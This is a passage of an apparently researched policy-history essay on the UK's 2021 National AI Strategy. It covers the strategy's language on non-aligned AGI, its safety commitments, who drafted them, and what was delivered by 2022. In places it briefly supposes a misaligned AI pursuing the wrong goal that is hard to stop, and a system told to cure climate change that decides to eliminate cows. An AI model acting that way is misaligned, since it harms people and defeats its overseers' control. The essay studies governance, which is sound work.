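The government wrote that AI could change the world long before any system "wakes up". That phrase misleadingly suggests that AGI would be dangerous because it was conscious. The worry about non-aligned AI does not depend on consciousness, since a system that competently pursued the wrong goal would be just as hard to stop if it felt nothing.

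The strongest pledge in the passage is to "actively direct the technology in a peaceful, human-aligned direction". Directing the technology, unlike watching it or taking AGI seriously, requires influence over the people who build it. Much of the leading research took place in private companies, and DeepMind, the most important one in Britain, belonged to Google. None of the listed actions would have let the government tell such a company how to train its systems.

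### "AI risk, safety, and long-term development"

The government returned to AGI on page 60, just before the third pillar's list of actions. It had earlier promised to take seriously the *possibility* of AGI. Here it said it took seriously the long-term *risk* of non-aligned AGI, and it didn't mention science fiction again. This is a stronger statement, because someone can think AGI is possible and expect it to turn out well.

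The next paragraph covers current dangers, such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure, then returns to future ones. The government said it had to protect the country from "bad actors using AI" and from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". *Future Proof* had made much the same distinction between misuse and accidents. The distinction matters for policy because the police and intelligence agencies can pursue people who misuse AI, but that would not help if the system itself were the problem.

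The passage is still vague about what the government feared. It does not mention human extinction, explain how an AI might become non-aligned, or estimate when AGI could arrive or how likely a disaster was. The lists of actions use the term "catastrophic risks" without defining it, so officials would have had to decide whether it meant a failed power grid or the end of civilisation.

### The safety commitments

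The government made nine promises that relate to long-term safety. The first five in this table are directly about it, and the other four come from wider programmes the government cited on page 60.

| No. | Promise | Owner | Deadline | Specific? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning to make government more aware of AI safety | Not named | 6 months in the command paper; 6–12 months in the web version | Partly | Yes |
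| 2 | Coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks | Office for AI | None | Partly | Partly |
| 3 | Monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly | "The government" | None | No | No |
| 4 | Work with national security, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | Not named | 12 months and beyond | No | Barely |
| 5 | Consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue | Central government, with national security bodies | None | No | Barely |
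| 6 | Review the approach to emerging technologies in the National Resilience Strategy | Not named | None | Partly | Yes |
| 7 | Explain how defence will develop and use AI | Ministry of Defence | 3 months | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Support safety through research on AI theory | UKRI | 12 months and beyond | Partly | Partly |
| 9 | Use investment-screening powers against a few "potentially concerning actors" | Not named | 12 months and beyond | Partly | Partly |

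The government attached no money to any of them. The only one with a clear owner, a firm date and a definite product was the Ministry of Defence's, and it was about the armed forces' use of AI rather than about AGI.

Horizon scanning was the best of the five promises on long-term risk, because an outsider could later ask whether the new functions existed and who worked in them. But the government did not say how many staff they would have, what they would look for or who would read the results, so a single official might have been enough to keep the promise.

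The government assigned responsibility for the cross-government assessment and said it would include, for example, evaluating technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure. These are sensible places to start, since officials need to understand the research to judge the risk. *Future Proof* had gone further and asked the government to bring in experts. The government also did not promise to publish the assessment, so Parliament might never have been able to judge its quality.

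The government wrote that taking a more precise and timely approach to monitoring was "critical" and that it "will work to do so". Without a measure of how precise or timely the existing approach was, nobody could show that its monitoring had failed to improve.

The two security promises would have been hard to check because much of the work would be secret. The promise to "consider" AI as a top-level security issue was also weak, because the government had already described its AI plans in the introduction as a "top-level economic, security, health and wellbeing priority". It did not say what would change if AI got that status, such as whether AI would have a regular place on the National Security Council's agenda.

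Ministers made firmer promises elsewhere in the strategy, saying that the CDEI would publish its assurance roadmap within three months and that a report on funding for AI companies would come out in autumn 2022. They could have made a similar promise on AGI, such as that a named unit would publish an assessment of long-term risk within a year. That would have cost little and would not have required the government to decide when AGI would arrive.

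#### Two deadlines and two lists

The command paper and the web version of the strategy give different deadlines for horizon scanning. The command paper defines the medium term as the "next 6 months", which would end on 22 March 2022. The web version that the UK government published on launch day says "next 6-12 months", so officials could have taken until September 2022. In early coverage, *UK National AI Strategy launched today* (2021), by the industry body techUK, used the shorter period, while City A.M.'s *A display of innovation and opportunity in the UK's National AI Strategy* used the longer one.

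Officials probably had the longer period in mind. The medium-term list also includes the study of funding for AI companies, which the government planned to report on in autumn 2022, well after six months. But the command paper is the version ministers formally presented to Parliament, so an MP could fairly have held them to March.

The summary table near the front also lists horizon scanning, which is missing from the action list at the end of the third pillar, where a cross-government assessment appears that is not in the table. These two items may be separate promises or two versions of the same one. If they are the same, the table's version is stronger because it has a deadline and describes ongoing work, whereas an assessment could end with a single report.

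In both the table and the action list, the government promised only to understand how to address catastrophic risks, but the aims differed. In the table, it wanted to know which public sector actions could "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks", so an official working from the table could have spent much of the time on advancing AI. In the action list, it wanted to know how to "anticipate and prevent" such risks. This is closer to what the existential-risk researchers had argued, since an extinction can't be mitigated after it has happened.

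#### Who would check

The government said it would publish "detailed and measurable plans" for the first stage later in 2021, followed by regular figures on progress. The Office for AI would be responsible for both delivering and monitoring the strategy. The AI Council would help to hold the government to account, but it could only advise. These arrangements suited promises about skills and investment, where progress could be measured, but were less useful for long-term risk because the government had not said what progress would look like.

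### How people received it

Industry welcomed the strategy and mostly did not mention AGI. The UK Government's launch press release quoted 15 people, including executives from Rolls-Royce, BT, GSK and NVIDIA, and none of them mentioned AGI or catastrophic risk. Even Demis Hassabis, whose company had set out to build AGI, spoke only of AI's benefits and said he was excited to see how the plan "translates into action". People rarely raise catastrophic risk in quotations for a government launch, so this says little about what they believed. Ministers also left AGI out of the rest of the press release, which is better evidence of the government's priorities because they chose its contents.

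The CBI, an employers' group, called the strategy a "crucial step", according to ITPro's *UK publishes ten-year plan to become an 'AI superpower'*. techUK opposed any AI-specific law as "undesirable and impractical", but was open to discussing common principles for regulators. It also expected the delivery plan to set out the level of investment after the Spending Review.

Others wanted stronger rules. The Institute for the Future of Work's *IFOW responds to UK Government AI Strategy* (2021) welcomed the government's ambition to lead in responsible technology but asked for an overarching accountability system, which would have gone further than leaving each regulator to oversee its own sector. Emre Kazim, one of the strategy's academic reviewers, and the lawyer Charles Kerrigan wrote in City A.M. that the strategy put innovation first throughout. They thought Britain might offer a trusted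 alternative to European rules, perhaps with Canada, India and Australasia, but that if it moved too far from the EU on data protection, companies might follow the larger market's rules and leave Britain isolated. They also wanted the government to say more clearly which boundaries it would not cross.

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI discussed the strategy on 14 March 2022. Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022) reports a survey held before the meeting, in which 53% of respondents thought governance was the most important pillar. Another 11% chose investment, 4% chose spreading AI across the economy, and 32% wanted equal priority for all three. The strategy gave the most pages to investment. The report does not give the number of respondents, and people who join a parliamentary group on AI policy are likely to care about governance.

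The speakers were more interested in skills. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford said state schools often did not offer further maths, which the best computer science courses in effect required, and that only 37 black students had got the top grade in it in 2016. Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce came closest to the long-term question, because she wanted regulation to cover AI's development "beyond existing applications". She also thought departments such as Education, Defence and the Treasury should help deliver the strategy. The group's six recommendations did not mention AGI or horizon scanning, although the command paper's deadline for horizon scanning was eight days away.

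Funding was the issue most often left unresolved. The University of Birmingham expected further announcements only after the Budget and Spending Review, and wrote that a promised network of regional research centres would be valuable "if this investment materialises". Some money for skills had come quickly, with 2,000 new scholarships for AI Masters students announced at the Conservative Party conference in October.

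Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh made the same point about safety in a much warmer response. They wrote that the government was "taking a leadership position" by accepting its responsibility to anticipate and manage unprecedented risks. They listed four commitments that needed funding in the Spending Review: horizon scanning, monitoring progress, AI safety research, and more computing power for academics.

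Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh's list was generous to the government, which had promised horizon scanning and closer monitoring but only a review on computing, and had not committed to a research programme on alignment. They may have chosen to read the strategy this way because ministers find it harder to abandon a promise after experts have publicly thanked them for it. The government had also said it would work with "leading researchers" on catastrophic risks, and they offered the help of their two institutes.

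## Who put the AGI language into the strategy

Nadine Dorries and Kwasi Kwarteng, the ministers who signed the National AI Strategy, probably did not write its passages on AGI. Dorries had only just taken up her post, and neither minister's foreword mentions AGI.

In Whitehall, the lead department normally drafts a strategy and sends it to other departments and No 10 for comment. Special advisers can ask for changes, and ministers approve the final text. Different people may therefore have suggested writing about AGI, chosen the words, and defended them if another department objected. The rival accounts partly credit different people with different tasks, so more than one could be true.

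### Four accounts

The Downing Street account depends mainly on Logan Graham, who was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI throughout the drafting. In a biography submitted to the US Congress in December 2025, Graham writes that he "conceived of and wrote the UK National AI Strategy". He knew the technical field, and he says he regularly briefed the Prime Minister, so he could have protected an unusual sentence that a department wanted to cut.

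The existential-risk researchers had the most detailed proposals. Toby Ord and colleagues published *Future Proof* three months before the strategy, partly to influence the government's "upcoming AI strategy". Ord had already advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. At least one supporter in the effective altruism movement has cited the strategy's AGI passage as an example of the report's influence on policy.

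In the strategy's acknowledgement, the UK government credits the AI Council with "a central role in gathering evidence" and does not mention any existential-risk group. The council had called for a national strategy and urged ministers to plan 10 to 50 years ahead. Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind, a company trying to build AGI, joined the council early in 2021, as work on the strategy was beginning. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Dame Wendy Hall, another member, said her 2017 review with Jérôme Pesenti "effectively led to the setting up of the national strategy".

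The simplest explanation is that officials in the Office for AI wrote the passages. The office published the strategy, and its deputy head for strategy presented the work to the AI Council three times in 2021. The office also received the main task on page 60, coordinating the assessment of long-term risk. Civil servants rarely claim public credit for what they draft, so their silence is only weak evidence against this explanation.

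### What Graham's claim is worth

Graham's claim is specific and first-hand, and he made it in a document for a legislature. But it appears in a biography, where people list their achievements, and another entry seems to overstate his role. He writes that he "established" a new science agency while co-leading science and technology policy. That agency was ARIA, which the Conservatives had promised before he joined No 10 and which several other people helped to create. He may similarly have used "wrote" to mean "helped to write".

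The claim that Graham "conceived of" the strategy is harder to accept literally, because he was not the first to want one. The AI Council started work on its *AI Roadmap* in June 2020, a month before he arrived, and a Lords committee had also asked for an AI strategy by the end of that year. Graham may have persuaded No 10 to adopt the idea or decided what form the strategy would take.

He does not mention the AGI passages either. Alongside the strategy he lists a review of computing, a programme to recruit AI talent and $20m more for Masters and doctoral students, which all fit the strategy's investment pillar. He had some reason to mention AGI, since he put these achievements under "AI security and policy" and now tests AI models for national security risks. But he was summarising two years' work in a few lines, and American politicians had little reason to care about one page of a British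 document, so the omission is only slight evidence that he wasn't responsible for the passages.

Graham's earlier research is better evidence that he could have written the passages. He co-wrote the 2020 paper on trustworthy AI with Miles Brundage and dozens of others, including Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, who both contributed to *Future Proof*, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER. Co-authors in a group that large may barely know one another, but Graham had clearly worked on some of the problems *Future Proof* covers before he entered government, so he did not need it to introduce him to them. He had also co-written a report on AI and equality in hiring, so extreme risks were not his only interest.

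### When the language appeared

The AI Council's *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 helps to date the change, because its recommendations do not mention AGI. Both the roadmap and the strategy discuss "AI winters", but draw different conclusions. The council wrote that "this time things are different" and pointed to advances that hundreds of millions of people were already using. The government used the winters to explain why people distrusted predictions, then argued that AGI deserved attention anyway. A drafter could have started from the council's paragraph, but would have had to add the point about AGI. The council was more worried that people who did not understand AI would be vulnerable to "over-persuasive hype or misplaced fear".

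On 22 February, DCMS replied to the Lords committee that had asked for a strategy. Ministers discussed jobs, online harms, biased algorithms and autonomous weapons, but not AGI or long-term safety. They cited Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute only for a survey of where AI researchers wanted to work. Ministers were answering the committee's recommendations one by one, and those did not cover AGI, which weakens the omission as evidence of their views.

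The Integrated Review, the government's plan for security, defence and foreign policy, followed in March. Ord and colleagues praised its attention to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats" but found it "surprisingly light on AI". They were looking for signs of official interest in extreme risks, so they would probably have quoted any passage on AGI.

The language therefore probably entered the government's published AI policy between March and September 2021, although officials may have discussed it privately before then. This makes the AI Council a less likely source, because it had published its main advice in January. *Future Proof* came out in the middle of the period, but Graham and the officials were working throughout it, so the dates don't show which of them was the source.

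### What the AI Council's minutes show

The council discussed the strategy at three meetings during those months, and the minutes contain no item on AGI or long-term AI safety.

On 11 March, the deputy head for strategy explained the strategy's scope and shared its first priorities, according to the AI Council's *Minutes* (2021). Members then discussed technical standards, research with the United States and how to measure Britain's strength in AI. Oliver Dowden, then digital secretary, told them the council would play a leading role in informing the strategy.

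The AI Council's *Minutes* (2021) for 18 May name diversity and public trust as themes that would run through the whole strategy. At the same meeting, Vallance described plans from the Integrated Review for new teams to scan the horizon for developments in science and technology. Officials may have adapted these plans into the strategy's promise of horizon scanning on AI safety.

By 9 September the text was nearly final. The AI Council's *Minutes of the Previous Meeting* (2021) describe the strategy's three pillars in almost the same words that the government published 13 days later. The deputy head also drew attention to the actions under each pillar, so members may well have seen the two published actions on horizon scanning for AI safety and on catastrophic risks. Members discussed the strategy's timing, its overall story, the Spending Review and the regions.

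Graham attended all three meetings, representing 10DS. The minutes list him among the officials in March and as an observer in May and September. An official presented the strategy each time, so Graham is unlikely to have written all of it alone. He could still have had a large role, since a special adviser could easily write important passages and leave the presenting to civil servants.

The minutes do not mention AGI, which is mild evidence that the council was not the source of the AGI language. The minutes are very brief, and the strategy was one of five or more items at each meeting. Still, if the council had pressed for such an unusual addition, the minutes would probably contain some trace of it. They give almost no indication of whether the idea came from No 10, officials or outside researchers.

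### The commitments compared with earlier proposals

The strategy's wording is the best evidence of outside influence. This table compares its main phrases on long-term risk with the closest ones in *Future Proof* and with other possible sources.

| Wording in the strategy | Closest wording from Ord and colleagues | Other possible source | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" | Human-level AI "not aligned with human objectives and values" | Books and articles on AI safety; Cummings's 2019 blog post | Same idea, different terms |
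| "extreme risks that could be made real with AGI" | "Extreme risks", the subject of the whole report | Ord's January evidence to the Lords | Close |
| "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI" | "Improve foresight and progress tracking in AI research" | The council's March session on measuring Britain's strength in AI | Close |
| "evaluating technical expertise in government" | "Bring more technical AI expertise into Government" | Downing Street's campaign for more scientists in government | Close, but the government promised only to evaluate |
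| "the value of research infrastructure" | Free computing for AI safety research and other socially useful work | The government's review of computing | Loose |
| "medium and long term horizon scanning functions" | Government capacity to "anticipate and monitor AI progress" | The Integrated Review | Loose |
| "mitigate catastrophic risks" | "Global catastrophic risks", one of two kinds of extreme risk | The Integrated Review | Partial |

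Each match alone is weak evidence, because officials had other reasons to think about expertise, computing and monitoring. But the government put all three in two consecutive sentences on page 60, as part of its response to long-term AI risk, and Ord and colleagues had also proposed them to reduce extreme risks from AI. A drafter who knew only the council's discussion of metrics or the computing review would have had little reason to combine them this way.

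The drafter still may not have used *Future Proof*. In January, Ord had asked the Lords for closer tracking of AI progress and more technical specialists. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists a paper on government monitoring of AI among its work from May to September 2021. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, an earlier set of proposals written with Britain in mind, also recommended longer-range assessments of catastrophic risks. Anyone who talked to these researchers could have picked up the same ideas.

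Some of the wording makes direct copying unlikely. The AI chapter of *Future Proof* refers to "human-level" AI rather than AGI. Ord called dangerous systems "unaligned", whereas the government wrote "non-aligned" and, more awkwardly, "non-human-aligned". An alignment researcher would probably also have avoided the misleading phrase about a system that "wakes up". The government left out some of the report's most distinctive proposals, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and changing the Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomous weapons. Someone in government probably knew the researchers' arguments and paraphrased them, perhaps with edits from colleagues who knew the subject less well.

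### Whom the footnotes cite

The passage headed "The longer term" has three footnotes on AGI and alignment. In the web version, their sources are a 2016 *Technology Review* article, Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) and a 2021 paper on AI ethics by GCHQ, the intelligence agency.

Russell also co-wrote the *Technology Review* article, with Allan Dafoe, so he is an author of two of the three sources. Cummings had relied on Russell's work in 2019, and existential-risk researchers knew it well, so these citations fit both the Downing Street account and the outside one. Dafoe later led the Centre for the Governance of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Anderljung worked. This connection to the Oxford researchers is weak, since anyone searching for a respectable article on existential risk from AI could have found it.

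None of the web version's 54 footnotes cites *Future Proof*, Ord's work or CSER. The strategy does use the survey of AI researchers that DCMS had cited in February, but this time the footnote credits only the Institute's American partner, Perry World House. A drafter working closely with the Oxford group would probably have cited something newer than a five-year-old magazine article. But officials may have preferred not to cite groups that were lobbying them, and a Berkeley computer scientist was a safer authority for a government document.

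The strategy cites the GCHQ paper in support of its promise to steer AI in a "human-aligned direction". Perhaps a security official suggested the paper, or the drafter wanted a government source for an unfamiliar idea. Ord and colleagues had also praised the paper, so the citation does not help decide between the accounts.

### What the outside groups claimed

The researchers claimed less credit for the strategy than their supporters gave them. In their joint statement, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not say they had helped to write it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported in January 2022 that *Future Proof* had been well received "at the highest levels". The centre did not list the AI strategy among its highlights for May to September 2021.

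The parliamentary group for future generations was much more willing to claim credit. *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) gave the group 95% of the credit for a Scottish policy commitment. It cited a thank-you letter from the Deputy National Security Adviser as evidence of the group's influence on the government's review of how it assessed risks. The report covered the year to June 2021, but it came out in October and included some events from September. It did not claim credit for the AI strategy. A CSER researcher commented under the report that the wider British network had probably played "a significant role" in the government's interest in long-term issues.

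Ministers were aware of the network. In July 2021, Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, said the government needed to "follow and understand the work" of organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute, according to CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. But she was speaking about national resilience, and she was not a minister in BEIS or DCMS.

Groups that depended on donors had good reason to advertise a success like the AGI passage, so their restraint suggests they had no proof that they caused it. They may also have kept quiet to protect their relationships with officials, who might not want outsiders taking credit for government policy. The supporter's claim about *Future Proof* goes further than anything these groups wrote, and the only evidence for it is the report's timing and similar wording.

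### The likeliest explanation

The evidence suggests that Graham was the most likely sponsor of the AGI language inside government, that officials in the Office for AI did much of the drafting, and that existential-risk researchers supplied many of the ideas. The evidence that Graham shaped the strategy as a whole is fairly strong, but it is much weaker for the AGI passages, where it depends on his knowledge, his position and his opportunity to influence the text. It is somewhat more likely than not that he proposed or defended them.

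The researchers' indirect influence is easier to establish. The phrase "extreme risks" and the group of proposals on page 60 are hard to explain unless someone involved had read the researchers' work or spoken to them. It is less certain that this influence came through *Future Proof*, since the same people had been making similar proposals for months. The AI Council probably did more to get the government to write a strategy than to shape what it wrote about AGI.

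These accounts are compatible. Researchers could have made the case to officials and advisers in the first half of 2021. Graham, who knew their field, could then have asked for a passage on long-term risk. The Office for AI could have written it using the Integrated Review's plans for horizon scanning, and ministers would only have had to leave it in.

The main alternative is that an official in the Office for AI had a personal interest in AI safety, wrote the passages and needed Graham only to support them, or at least not object. This would explain why the government gave the main task to the Office for AI and no specific task to No 10. But an adviser who wanted the work done might also have assigned it to the office, since it already coordinated AI policy across departments.

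### Records that would settle it

Four kinds of evidence could show who was responsible:

- **Drafts.** The command paper is labelled "Version 1.2", and its list of actions differs slightly from the one on the web. For example, only the command paper's list includes investing in the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. If a draft from before June 2021 already contained the AGI passages, the published *Future Proof* could not be their source, although an early copy or a conversation with its authors could be. Tracked changes might show who added them.
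- **Clearance emails.** Messages between the Office for AI, No 10, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury would show whether anyone tried to remove the passages and who insisted on keeping them.
- **Meeting notes.** Records of meetings with Ord, CSER or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would show what these groups asked for and whether officials asked them to comment on a draft.
- **Interviews.** Graham could explain what he meant by "wrote". Sana Khareghani and the deputy head for strategy could describe the drafting. The minutes do not name the deputy head, but five officials from the Office for AI, besides Khareghani, attended all three meetings.

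Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to request the documents from DSIT, the department that took over the Office for AI's work. Officials can withhold records of how the government made a policy if the public interest favours secrecy, but the case for secrecy is usually weaker once the policy is complete. If DSIT withholds the documents, historians may have to wait until about 2041, when the 2021 files that the government has chosen to preserve are due to reach the National Archives. Interviews would be quicker but less reliable, because the people involved now know how important AI became and may remember their part as larger than it was.

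## What the civil departments delivered by the end of 2022

Civil servants in the Office for AI and its two parent departments, BEIS and DCMS, had to carry out most of the strategy's safety promises. By December 2022 they had launched a standards body, started a review of computing and outlined how Britain would regulate AI. The public record does not show that they had set up horizon scanning on AI safety or assessed the long-term risk.

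The table covers the promises on governance and long-term risk, plus the computing review. Some entries have two deadlines because the command paper and the web version of the strategy give different dates.

| Promise | Deadline | What the record shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning on AI safety | March or September 2022 | DCMS was still considering how to do it in July 2022 | Probably not delivered |
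| Assessment of long-term AI safety and risks | None | No published assessment | Probably not completed |
| More precise and timely monitoring of AI progress | None | Work on measuring the size of the AI industry, but not AI's abilities | No sign of delivery |
| Work on catastrophic risks with defence, security and researchers | September 2022 and beyond | Nothing in the civil departments' main updates | Unknown |
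| Plan for carrying out the strategy | End of 2021 | AI Action Plan, July 2022 | Over six months late |
| Regular figures on progress | None | Still in development in July 2022 | No sign of delivery |
| White paper on regulation | Early 2022 | Policy paper in July 2022, white paper in March 2023 | About a year late |
| Review of computing needs | March or September 2022 | Under way by July 2022, reported in March 2023 | At least five months late |
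| AI Standards Hub pilot | March or September 2022 | Announced in January 2022, launched in October | Delivered |
| CDEI assurance roadmap | December 2021 | Published in December 2021 | On time |
| Work towards an algorithmic transparency standard | March or September 2022 | Standard published in November 2021 | Early |

### The AI Action Plan

Ministers had promised "detailed and measurable plans" for the strategy's first stage before the end of 2021. The government published its AI Action Plan on 18 July 2022. Most of the plan lists what departments had already done or started. For example, the Treasury had extended research tax relief to the costs of data and cloud computing, and the Rural Payments Agency was using AI to identify crops from Earth observation data.

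The draft plan may have made the strategy's impact easier to measure than the final version did. In April, members of the AI Council (2022) discussed the "high-level indicators" proposed for measuring that impact and suggested publishing the reasoning behind them. They also asked whether the plan could report progress on the strategy's actions in more detail. The published plan has no indicators, only a commitment to develop "appropriate metrics", and it does not go through the actions one by one.

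The web version of the strategy lists ten actions on governance. Seven have at least a loosely matching entry in the Action Plan. The three that don't are the update to the public sector's guide on AI ethics and safety, the assessment of long-term risk, and the work on catastrophic risks. The plan also doesn't mention AGI or horizon scanning.

These omissions do not prove that nobody did the work. The Alan Turing Institute was already updating the ethics guide when the strategy came out, but ministers left that out of the plan too. However, the plan was the government's first full progress report, and it included much smaller items, such as a new careers profile for AI data scientists. If a team had been watching for dangerous AI, ministers would have had good reason to mention it.

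### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning should have been the easiest long-term promise to confirm. The first real clue is in DCMS's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), which was published on the same day as the Action Plan and said that the department's approach would "require consideration of how to ensure an effective and holistic horizon scanning function". The deadline in the command paper had passed four months earlier, but the one in the web version was still two months away.

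On 27 September, five days after the later deadline, Jill Carman, deputy head of the Office for AI, updated the AI Council on the strategy. She said the team was still refining its work programme for the year ahead and asked members what the priorities should be. The minutes do not mention horizon scanning or long-term risk.

The strongest evidence dates from February 2023, when an MP asked what assessment the government had made of the safety of "human-level machine learning systems". Paul Scully, a minister in the new science department, replied that the government would "look for ways to ensure effective horizon scanning" for immediate and long-term risks (Parallel Parliament). Almost 17 months after the strategy, he was still describing horizon scanning as something to arrange. That June, he listed it among the new central functions that the regulation white paper "proposes" (Parallel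 Parliament).

Two innocent explanations are possible. DCMS and Scully were describing horizon scanning for the regulatory system, whereas the strategy had promised to make government in general more aware of AI safety, so these could have been separate functions. Officials might also have used an existing body. According to Parallel Parliament, the independent Regulatory Horizons Council was already looking out for new technologies in 2021. Patrick Vallance had also told the AI Council about plans for new science teams with a similar job.

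Both explanations are possible, but neither fits Scully's answer well. He was asked about the safety of human-level AI, and naming a team already working on it would have made him look better prepared. There was therefore probably no dedicated team at the end of 2022, although someone in government may have been following the subject as part of another job.

### The assessment of long-term risk

The assessment is harder to judge because it had no deadline and could have been an internal paper. The MP had asked for an assessment, but Scully did not cite one. He described the forthcoming white paper, technical standards, the CDEI's assurance roadmap and research funding.

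Scully's reply is good evidence that there was no completed assessment that ministers could discuss. His department was only 13 days old, which might explain the lack of detail, but it had taken over the Office for AI, the unit responsible for coordinating the assessment. Officials there would probably have known if they had finished one. The reply is much weaker evidence against unfinished or secret work.

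Omissions in other sources are weaker evidence. When an MP asked in November 2022 about making AI safe enough for industry to use, the business minister Nusrat Ghani pointed to the July regulation paper, according to Parallel Parliament. She did not mention AGI, but she had little reason to in answering that question. The AI Council's minutes for April and September 2022 are as brief as earlier ones. Logan Graham's short list of his achievements in No 10 includes the computing review but not an assessment of long-term risk or a horizon-scanning team.

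Even a short assessment could have been useful. Officials could have listed who in government understood the most advanced systems, which companies were building them and what information those companies shared. They could then have asked what the government would do if progress suddenly sped up. This would have taken a few people some months.

There is no sign of better monitoring either. The closest item in the Action Plan is "new baseline data on the size and scale of the UK's AI sector". Counting companies helps officials see whether the industry is growing, but not whether AI systems are becoming more capable or harder to control.

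### The July 2022 paper on regulation

In July 2022 DCMS combined two of the strategy's three options, proposing to keep the existing regulators and give them six common principles:

- AI should be used safely.
- It should be technically secure and work as designed.
- It should be transparent and explainable where this matters.
- Its makers and users should consider fairness.
- An identifiable person or company should always be legally responsible for it.
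- People should be able to contest its decisions.

Each regulator would decide what the principles meant in its own field. In one of DCMS's examples, a start-up has built a customer service product on a large language model and wants to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. The regulators in those fields would explain what they expected, jointly if possible, and the company could design its product to comply. The department argued that regulators who knew a field would judge its risks better than a central body with a fixed list.

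The principles would have no legal force at first, and DCMS wanted regulators to consider guidance and voluntary measures before anything stricter. It saw no immediate need for legislation but did not rule it out. Regulators had very different powers, so two that agreed on what fairness required might still be unable to enforce it equally. The Information Commissioner could fine an organisation for breaking data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not fine one for breaking equality law.

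DCMS also declined to adopt a fixed definition of AI like the one the European Union had proposed. Instead, it described two features that make AI hard to regulate. AI systems are adaptive, meaning that they learn from data in ways that people may struggle to explain, and autonomous, meaning that they can act without continuing human control. Both features are also central to worries about non-aligned AGI, but DCMS used them to raise more ordinary questions, such as who is liable when a self-driving car crashes.

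AI Council members supported the approach in September but wanted more clarity on how the government would measure risk. Officials told the council that others had welcomed it too. Their feedback was mainly about how regulators would coordinate, whether principles without legal force would work, and whether the system would fit with other countries' rules.

### Whether the paper fits the commitment on AGI

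DCMS asked regulators to focus on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", ten months after the government had said it took the long-term risk of AGI seriously. AGI was hypothetical, so a regulator who followed the request literally would have ignored its risks.

The conflict may be about more than one word. DCMS wanted to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", because it thought the risks depended mainly on how people used it. This works for a credit-scoring program, which can do little harm until a lender starts using it, but works badly for a system that is dangerous because of its capabilities and the goals it has learned. If a company trains a very capable model and tests it privately, before it has customers or gives medical or financial advice, it is unclear which regulator would be responsible. A misaligned model could already be dangerous at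 this stage.

The two policies were arguably compatible. The instruction was for bodies such as the medicines regulator and Ofcom, which could hardly plan for AGI and might have burdened businesses if they tried. The strategy had given the long-term question to the Office for AI. DCMS also wrote that Britain might need to prepare for "future risks associated with widespread use of AI", for example by encouraging developers to prioritise safety and robustness. It wanted its horizon scanning to cover long-term as well as immediate risks.

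This defence depends on someone in central government doing the work that regulators were told to leave alone. Without a working horizon-scanning function or an assessment, even a sensible division of labour would have left nobody responsible for the more distant risk. The paper made the missing central work more important, though it did not contradict the strategy outright.

The government also knew that AI was becoming more general. DCMS mentioned the large language models GPT-3 (OpenAI), Chinchilla (DeepMind) and LaMDA (Google) four months before ChatGPT came out. It listed the exposure of private training data, harmful content and bias as problems with such models. These were real problems, but also the ones that existing regulators could most easily recognise.

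The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) wanted the government to go further. Its submission to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, recommended considering "more cross-cutting and anticipatory regulation" for extreme risks, especially as AI became more capable. CLTR also asked for experts outside the individual regulators who could spot gaps between them. Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy and a contributor to *Future Proof*, co-wrote the submission.

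In February 2023 the same committee heard how unclear the boundary was. Katherine Fletcher MP asked what would happen if a long-term planning system, told to cure climate change, decided to get rid of all cows. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Adrian Joseph of BT, an AI Council member, thought the government's plans were "the right models for now", but he wanted clarity about "what is meant by real and unacceptable risk" and said Fletcher's example might count. If a government adviser who supported the plans was unsure, regulators probably were too.

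### The computing review and the AI Standards Hub

Two other promises from the strategy show what the civil departments could do when they had a clear product to deliver.

The first was the Future of Compute review, which DCMS launched to assess how much computing Britain needed, since training advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips. The UK government said the review would make recommendations for a long-term plan. The Turing Institute contributed a separate study of what AI researchers needed. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Turing fellow, led the review's independent panel, which reported in March 2023.

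The report was late, but the review had a leader, a defined question and a published result, and the problem it examined still existed. A few weeks before the panel reported, Sir Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford told MPs that university researchers risked being left behind because nobody organised their access to computing "terribly systematically", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

The review covered the needs of science and business, so it was much broader than *Future Proof*'s request for computing to support safety and other socially useful research. It could help safety researchers, but it was not itself a safety measure.

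The second was the AI Standards Hub. Technical standards are agreed descriptions of good practice, such as how to test software or manage data. They are usually voluntary, but regulators can refer to them and customers can demand them. Countries that send experts to the international committees have more say in the standards, and the hub was meant to increase Britain's contribution. DCMS announced the pilot on 12 January 2022, according to Parallel Parliament, and the hub opened that October. The Turing Institute led it, with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory.

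The hub had several advantages over the work on long-term risk. The government was already working with both partner bodies on standards when it published the strategy. Businesses wanted standards because they make products easier to sell abroad, and people worried about public trust wanted them because they give auditors something to check. Most importantly, the Turing Institute was clearly responsible for the hub. No one was named as responsible for the promised horizon scanning, and few people outside the small network of existential-risk researchers would have complained if it hadn't happened.

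The Office for AI was evidently able to complete projects. Dame Wendy Hall told MPs in February 2023 that it had implemented the recommendations of her 2017 review with Jérôme Pesenti. Hall was not a neutral judge, because she had co-written the review and sat on the AI Council, but the degree courses and other programmes did exist.

### What got in the way

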